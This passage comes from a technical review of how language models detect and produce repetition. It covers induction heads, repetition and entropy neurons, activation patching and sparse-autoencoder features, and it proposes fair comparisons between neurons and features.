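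At a given token, a neuron in the last fifth of the model can't affect an induction head in an earlier layer, so any effect between them must run from the head to the neuron. But the layer order doesn't show that they interact at all, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that the layer-by-layer ablations show repetition neurons amplifying the heads' copying signals.

### The dispute over middle and late layers

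In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and neurons in the last layer copy. They are also co-authors of the later study, which argues against this. If the middle neurons were the detectors, removing them should badly damage recognition of patterns, but it cost only 2 to 7 points. The later study concludes that late neurons do most of the work of representing the pattern. (Its closing section nevertheless calls the two groups "detectors" and "replicators" again.)

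The ablations don't settle this either. Doan and colleagues accept that later layers may compensate when the middle neurons are removed. Late neurons could also be essential without recognising anything, because the model can't give the right answer if the last step fails. Since repetition neurons are concentrated in the later layers, the 250 chosen from the middle probably include many with lower scores. Two-fifths of the layers belonged to none of the three groups, so neurons there might be important too.

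### What patching would add

Activation patching, described in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), is better suited to questions about order. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see what changes.

Researchers could test the cascade with two texts, one in which a block of random tokens occurs twice and another in which an unrelated block replaces the first copy.

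1. Record the outputs of the induction heads and the activations of the repetition neurons in both texts.
2. Run the text without the repeat again, but insert the heads' outputs from the text with the repeat. If the neurons become active, the heads' signal is enough to activate them.
3. Do the same again while holding the neurons at their original values for the unrepeated text. Any part of the heads' effect that disappears must have passed through the neurons.

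Suppose step 2 raises the score of the copied token by 4.0, and step 3 raises it by only 1.5. The neurons then account for 2.5 of the 4.0, or about 63%. Ablation alone can't give this figure. Doan and colleagues suggest similar follow-up work, but no known study has done it for their neurons.

Patching the neurons in the other direction would test whether they can promote copying on their own. They can if inserting their activations from the repeated text made the model more likely to copy even though the heads had found no repeat.

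### A second role: setting confidence

Some neurons that respond to copying don't promote it. Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 2378, an entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, makes the model less confident within a copied passage.

The mechanism depends on how the model turns its final residual stream into predictions. The model rescales this vector with LayerNorm, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. In GPT-2 small, the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions and measure how strongly the matrix responds to each. The matrix hardly responds to about a dozen of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, so they can change the vector a lot with little direct effect on any token's score.

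Their effect comes from LayerNorm. Let $x$ be the residual stream without the neuron's contribution, $u$ the neuron's output vector, $a$ its activation and $w_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. If $u$ is at right angles to $x$ and the matrix ignores it, then, leaving out some details of LayerNorm,

$$\text{score}_t \approx \frac{c\,(w_t \cdot x)}{\sqrt{|x|^2 + a^2|u|^2}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The neuron appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every token. If $|x|$ is 3 and $a|u|$ is 4, the length of the vector rises from 3 to 5, and every score shrinks to 60% of its original value.

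To check this, the researchers set neurons to their average activation, once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made little difference for randomly chosen neurons but removed most of the entropy neurons' effect. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in those two families must work partly in some other way.

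### How induction heads activate entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads drive these neurons, by disabling the heads and recording the neurons' activations on copied 100-token passages. They disabled a head by making it attend only to the first token of the text, as many heads already do when the pattern they respond to is absent.

Disabling head 5.1 lowered the average activation of neuron 2378 during the repeat from about 9 to about 4. Disabling head 5.5 or head 6.9 alone made little difference, but disabling all three heads brought the activation close to its level when the text first appeared. Disabling comparison heads from the same layers had little effect. For long exact repeats, these results are much better evidence of a link from heads to neurons than the joint ablation, because they measure the neuron's activation directly.

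Neuron 2378 could be responding to the particular tokens that the heads copy, or to a general sign that copying is under way. To find out which, the researchers replaced head 5.1's output with its average over the second copy, which keeps what the outputs have in common and removes what is specific to each token. The neuron's activation fell only to about 8, so most of the signal is general, as we would expect if the neuron responds to a repeated passage regardless of its content.

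The heads' signal alone isn't enough to activate the entropy neurons, though. When the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into the first copy, where nothing had repeated yet, the neurons hardly responded. The researchers suggest that a later component might require signals from both induction heads and duplicate-token heads before it activates the neurons.

Their measurements of what each component adds to the neurons' input also fit an indirect route. For five of the six entropy neurons they studied, induction heads made no strong direct contribution to the input and often lowered it. Head 11.8 and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 contributed much more, so something between the induction heads and the entropy neurons probably converts the signal. Those MLP blocks would be a good place to look for neurons that detect repeated passages.

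The exception is neuron 2870, which gets a strong direct contribution from induction heads. It is highly active only during the first few tokens of a copy, when a match could still be a coincidence, and it makes the model less confident there. Lower confidence is useful because, for example, if "Mr. Smith" has appeared earlier and the model reaches another "Mr.", a different surname might follow. Head 5.1, which needs at least two matching tokens, raises the neuron's activation at first and lowers it later in the copy.

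The researchers also tested 1,000 natural passages containing a repeated six-token sequence. Capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 20%, compared with 70% for the 100-token copies. The longer matches in the 100-token copies may explain the difference, but the natural passages also differed in the distance between copies and in the surrounding text.

Other neurons instead raise the model's confidence during copying. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. Several became more active during copying, and capping the activations of three of them made the model less confident. A neuron that becomes more active during copying may therefore either raise or lower confidence.

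### Later tests of entropy neurons

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its variable divisor with a constant, one block at a time, and trained the models briefly after each change to let them adapt. Setting any of the top three entropy neurons to its average made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Similar training with LayerNorm left in place reduced the neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

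*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some SAE features in directions the unembedding matrix nearly ignores also change entropy, apparently through RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm. Other features in those directions had almost no effect, so a component's direction alone isn't enough to determine its role.

Entropy neurons might also limit copying when the context is wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts like "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from its training, or give another answer. The researchers set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activation and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons.

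When Phi-1.5 originally gave some other answer, it switched to copying in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. When it originally used its own knowledge, it switched in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The main figures for other models were 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effect is small. A small effect is expected from the mechanism, since pure rescaling can't change which token ranks first. The few switches presumably come from the neurons' slight direct effects on scores that were already close.

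*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that typically turns a text predictor into an assistant. These neurons therefore don't explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

### Reducing loops without losing the examples

Doan and colleagues also repeated Hiraoka and Inui's test on looping texts, switching off either induction heads or the neurons in one group of layers. Switching off neurons in the late layers reduced the number of looping texts by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of induction heads also reduced it sharply, but removing more heads brought some of the loops back. Removing random heads also reduced looping somewhat. This fits Mahaut and Franzon's finding that many heads each contribute a little to a spontaneous loop, while a repeat set up by the prompt depends more on a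 few heads.

Switching off late neurons or induction heads is risky because the model also needs them for the pattern tasks. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers, which also reduced looping. They checked how this affected performance on two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and translating into English. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Higher scores are better, up to 1 for F1 and 100 for BLEU.

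| Measure | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on patterned inputs | Falls 2 to 7 points | Falls 38 to 68 points |
| Review classification with five examples (F1, originally 0.889) | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| Translation (change in BLEU) | −0.8 to +0.2 | −12.0 to −3.6 |

The middle neurons are clearly the safer choice in this model, but the practical tasks give less reason to prefer them in the other two. Switching off late neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B never lowered BLEU by more than 0.8 points and sometimes raised it, by as much as 2.9.

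The benefit for ordinary translation is also doubtful. Doan and colleagues say that switching off middle neurons reduced unwanted repetition in translations. Less repetition should have raised the share of distinct word pairs, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B that share fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.005.

Entropy neurons are also a poor target, because switching them off would tend to make the model more confident in the copy. Making them more active could help a model escape a loop if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but not if it uses greedy decoding.

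Switching off the middle neurons only after a loop starts, as in the loop experiment, may avoid most of the harm to the model's use of examples in its prompt. A program can easily detect a loop by looking for three copies of the same ten tokens. It would also be worth checking deliberate copying, such as quoting a forum post or continuing a table, because neither the pattern tasks nor the translations test it.

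## Are single neurons the right unit for describing repetition detection?

Switching off hundreds of selected neurons stops some repetition loops but leaves many others. The selection may have missed some neurons. The model might also represent repetition as a pattern across many neurons that have other uses too, so no single neuron would carry the whole signal.

Interpretability researchers have a general reason to expect this. A model may have more features to represent than it has neurons, where a feature is any property of the text, such as being in French or having occurred before. It can represent them all by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. This is called superposition, a common explanation for polysemantic neurons.

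### How four neurons could hold six features

Suppose a model has four neurons, and each feature activates a different pair of them. There are six possible pairs, so the model can represent up to six features.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computer code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
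| Poetry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contract | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 would pass the test with blocks of random tokens, because random tokens are not French or code. It would still be active on French text without repetition, and zeroing it would affect the model's handling of French as well as its copying.

A later layer can get a better signal by combining all four activations:

$$s = a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4$$

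This combination gives 2 for a repeated passage and 0 for French, recipes, code and poetry. If activations add when features occur together, a repeated French passage produces activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the combination again gives 2. It therefore detects repetition in all these kinds of text, which no single neuron does.

The drawback is that some features interfere with each other. A contract contributes −2, so a repeated passage in a contract gives 0. The four activations for that passage are all 1, the same as for a French recipe with no repetition. Superposition works well only if such coincidences are rare.

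When many neurons respond to repetition, the cause could be superposition or redundancy. If ten redundant neurons each carry the whole signal, a researcher can detect repeats from any one of them but has to switch off all ten to remove the signal. In superposition, each neuron carries a small part of the signal mixed with other features, so one neuron is a poor detector. Loops that continue after ablation are consistent with both explanations. In Pythia 1B, Slonski found one MLP activation that separated repeated from unrepeated tokens almost perfectly. This looks more like redundancy, though his texts may not have contained the features that would interfere.

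### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the features from the model's activations. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record a vector $x$ at each token, often the residual stream after a particular layer. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f_i$, then uses the list to build an approximation of $x$:

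$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$, while the language model itself stays fixed. A common version minimises

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \beta \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the right-hand term rewards low feature activation. An SAE feature is one entry in the list, with activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$.

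The four-neuron example shows why the penalty helps. The repeated French passage has activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Describing it one neuron at a time takes a total feature activation of 4. If the "repeated" and "French" directions each have length 1, describing it as their sum takes an activation of about 1.41 for each, or 2.83 in total. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it without anyone having to specify repetition as a feature.

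Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, trained autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models. The autoencoders keep only the 50 or 100 largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. For Qwen3-8B, each autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features. The researchers also excluded extremely large residual-stream vectors, which are most common at the first token of a text, from the training data. In Llama 2, long runs of one repeated word produce similarly large vectors, so a filter like this could remove such runs from an autoencoder's training data.

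### Repetition features in Qwen models

To find repetition features, Deng and colleagues collected answers in which the model had started looping on its own. For each repeated token, they calculated how much each feature's activation changed from the token's first occurrence to its last, and looked for the features with the largest increases.

The *Qwen-Scope* comparison improves on Hiraoka and Inui's score, which averages over whatever tokens come before and after a loop begins. If a model writes "The driveway?" ten times, the *Qwen-Scope* method compares the first "driveway" with the tenth. Because the word is the same both times, a feature doesn't score higher just for responding to that word.

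In one looping answer from Qwen3-8B, a repetition feature's activation rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high. In an answer without repetition, it stayed near zero throughout, so the feature is probably not just responding to late positions in a text.

Deng and colleagues then changed the features while the model was writing, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

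$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ made more of the normally loop-free answers repetitive, and a negative $\alpha$ reduced repetition in loop-prone answers. As with neurons, the reduction is stronger evidence than the increase.

The same features were highly active in loops and in ordinary repetition, though the researchers had expected the two to involve different features. In one example of ordinary repetition, a user asks the model to repeat a 35-word request before answering it. In another, the model copies the options of a multiple-choice question, such as "Postwar Era, 1945 - 1965", and comments on each. The 35-word copy resembles a forum quotation much more than a loop does, because a person wrote the original and the model copies it once.

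These two examples are good evidence that the features are not specific to loops. They don't show whether the features respond to passages or to single repeated words, because there was no shuffled copy. They also don't rule out a response to certainty.

The researchers therefore decided against training the model to keep the features inactive, because that might have damaged normal copying. Instead, they amplified the features to produce looping answers and used these as bad examples during reinforcement learning. In three models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, tested on about 10,000 prompts, this reduced looping much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

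### Features that cause repetition without detecting it

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, also report repetition features, but they selected them differently. They amplified one SAE feature at a time, asked the model a question, and kept the feature if the answer was repetitive enough. In choosing features, they did not consider whether a feature was active on repeated text.

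They measured repetition with a score based on single words. In its simplest form, it is the share of words in a text that occur more than once. If we ignore capitals, the forum sentence about the bus scores 3/12, or 0.25, because it contains "the" three times. Adding either an exact copy or a shuffled copy after the sentence raises the score to 1, so the score can't distinguish a repeated passage from the same words in a different order.

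A feature qualified if amplifying it gave a score of at least 0.4. The researchers then changed all the qualifying features in one layer together, and the table shows the resulting scores on questions that ask for lists.

| Model and layer | No change | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
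| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Much of the contrast between the two kinds of amplification follows from how the features were selected. The repetition features are defined as those that raised the score when amplified, and the other features are those that did not. The threshold is also close to GPT-2 small's normal score of 0.37 on these questions.

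The last column is better evidence because the researchers did not select features by the effect of turning them down. The comparison still lacks a control column in which the researchers turn down other features. On everyday questions, where answers were less repetitive to begin with, turning down all the repetition features changed the score by 0.03 or less.

According to their descriptions, many of the features concern names, dates or mathematics, which suggests a simple explanation for the effect of amplifying them. One Gemma-2-2B feature responds to the name "Tom", and one in GPT-2 small responds to the television show *Game of Thrones*. Amplifying the "Tom" feature at every step may well make the model write "Tom" again and again. Yao and colleagues did not exclude such features, whereas the translation study of LLaMA2-7B did.

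These features can therefore cause repetition, but there is little reason to think they detect it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues overstates their role when it cites them as directions that explicitly encode repetition. The *Qwen-Scope* features are better candidates for repetition detectors because they were chosen for their response to repeated tokens.

### A few dozen neurons that vary together

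In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied neurons as a group. They defined a loop almost as Hiraoka and Inui did, but also required at least 50 tokens without repetition before it. For each text, they averaged every neuron's activation over the relevant tokens. They then trained a classifier to separate looping texts from normal ones, with a penalty that favored using few neurons.

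Across 23 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, this method selected 20 to 61 neurons per model, with an average of 37. In an initial test on seven of the models, the classifier was right 96% to 99% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final selection contained 26 of the model's 458,752 neurons.

If ten neurons carry the same information, the penalty favours a classifier that uses only one of them. So 26 neurons may be enough to recognise a loop in Llama-3.1-8B even if thousands respond to it.

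The selected neurons' activations also tend to vary together. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the patterns of joint variation that account for most of the differences between texts. On average, one pattern accounted for 53% of the variance and three for 80%. If 37 neurons varied independently and by equal amounts, one pattern would account for about 3%. The neurons therefore act partly as a group, although reaching 90% took 17 patterns on average.

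The researchers tried two interventions, one on the main joint patterns and one on the individual neurons, and compared the strongest increase with the strongest decrease for each. In all 23 models, the repetition rate was higher with the increase, by an average of 0.119 for the joint patterns and 0.029 for the neurons. The larger difference for the joint patterns doesn't show that they matter more, since the two interventions work differently, and the researchers warn against ranking them by these figures.

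Fine-tuning can change the joint patterns. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat more or less. Training on example answers rotated the patterns by an average of 26 to 28 degrees, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rotated them by only 4 to 7 degrees. A description based on a fixed combination of neurons may therefore become outdated after fine-tuning, even if the same neurons are still involved.

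### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so researchers can study them without training a second network, such as an SAE, and can follow the same neuron throughout the model's training. An SAE also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and the part it misses, called the error term, may contain some of the repetition signal.

SAE features can also divide a concept in unhelpful ways. In splitting, a general feature for repeated text might be replaced by separate ones for repeated code, names and prose. In absorption, a feature for web addresses might also represent the repetition of an address, leaving the general feature inactive there. Either problem could make a feature look like a detector of one kind of repeat, even if the model treats all repeats alike.

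Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons have also been underrated as a way to trace a model's computation. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They scored neurons and SAE features by their estimated effect on this choice, kept those with the highest scores, and set everything else to its average. They measured how much of the model's preference survived:

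$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{kept units only} - \text{everything averaged}}{\text{full model} - \text{everything averaged}}$$

If the preference for "are" is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 in the fully averaged model, and 4.8 in the model with only the kept units, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0), or 0.95.

Earlier comparisons often represented neurons by the output of the MLP block, a poor choice because that output mixes all the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, they needed about 100 times fewer units. SAE features still did somewhat better, but when the researchers estimated each unit's effect more accurately, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and closed the gap.

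Single neurons sometimes had a large effect. Changing one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" But the full circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

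A small circuit also doesn't rule out superposition. In the four-neuron example, a repeated passage activates only two neurons, but both have other uses. The results for verbs and for repeats in protein models show that a task can depend on few neurons, but each of those neurons may have more than one meaning.

Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate units. A neuron that stays active throughout a 100-token quotation would count 100 times, so a simple mechanism could look like a large circuit. The same would happen with an SAE feature.

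### Do neurons and SAE features pick up the same signal?

None of these papers tests neurons and SAE features on the same repeated text, so the evidence is indirect. Some neurons and some *Qwen-Scope* features become more active during loops, and changing either affects how often models loop. The neurons and features could carry the same signal, or they could carry different signals that both rise during loops, such as match length and certainty.

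An SAE feature in the residual stream may not come from neurons at all, because attention heads also write to the residual stream. A repetition feature could reflect the induction heads' output directly, like the induction features that Kissane and colleagues found in attention outputs.

This is fairly easy to check. A feature's input before ReLU is a sum of contributions from everything that has written to the residual stream. Neuron $j$ contributes

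$$a_j \left(e_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_j\right)$$

to the input of feature $i$. Suppose the input rises by 6.0 when a quotation begins, with 5.0 of this coming from attention heads and 1.0 from neurons. The feature would then mainly reflect the heads. If most of the rise came from a few neurons that are themselves active on quotations, the feature and the neurons would be two descriptions of the same thing. The heads could still matter indirectly by activating the neurons.

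It is also unclear whether neurons or features better separate short repeats from long ones. Wang and colleagues average each neuron's activation over the repeated region, so their results don't show whether activation rises as the match gets longer. The *Qwen-Scope* features were active on both short answer options and a 35-word request, but these two examples don't establish how activation depends on length.

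Keeping only the 50 or 100 largest activations could make an SAE feature look more selective than the underlying signal. Suppose a feature's activation before this cutoff is 0.3 after one matching token and 6.0 after twenty. If 100 other features are above 0.3, the weak activation is set to zero. The feature then appears to ignore a single repeated token, although the residual stream contains a weak response to it.

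Yao and colleagues made 4,500 texts in which a group of one, two or five tokens repeats, and 1,000 in which a whole text occurs five times, but used them only to choose their repetition score. Running these texts through a model while recording neurons and SAE features would show how the response of each depends on the length of the repeated unit. The texts contain many copies of that unit, so a test of quotations would also need versions with only two.

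### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for the comparison. Wang and colleagues have found loop-related neurons in it, and autoencoders are available for its MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. A fair test would keep several things the same:

- The neurons and features should come from the same layer and, as far as possible, the same part of it. Comparing neurons with features of the MLP output avoids giving the features direct access to the attention heads' signal.
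- Researchers should choose both using the same score and the same texts, then test them on new texts. A layer has 14,336 neurons, while the residual-stream autoencoders that Yao and colleagues used have about 32,000 features. The larger pool is more likely to contain one that does well by chance.
- Each comparison should use equal numbers, such as the best neuron against the best feature, then the best ten of each.
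- Interventions should change the residual stream by the same amount. When researchers change an SAE feature, they should keep the error term, so that the autoencoder's mistakes don't count as effects of the feature.

The texts should include different match lengths and repeat distances, shuffled copies, and predictable text without repetition. They should also cover several languages and kinds of writing, because a neuron that seems to respond only to repetition in English prose may respond to other things in other text. A simple classifier trained on all the layer's neurons would show how much information about repetition they contain together.

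If the best neuron did about as well as this classifier, a single neuron would be enough to describe repetition detection. If ten neurons did well but one did not, a small group would be the natural unit. If one SAE feature did well but even a large group of individually selected neurons did badly, that would support the idea that the signal is a direction spread across many neurons.

Whether single neurons are the right unit may depend on the kind of repeat. The response of neuron 1168 in GPT-2 small to a repeated word can be described fairly simply, whereas a long quotation may involve several neurons that respond at its start, throughout it or near its end. Researchers should therefore score repeated words, repeated passages and loops separately.
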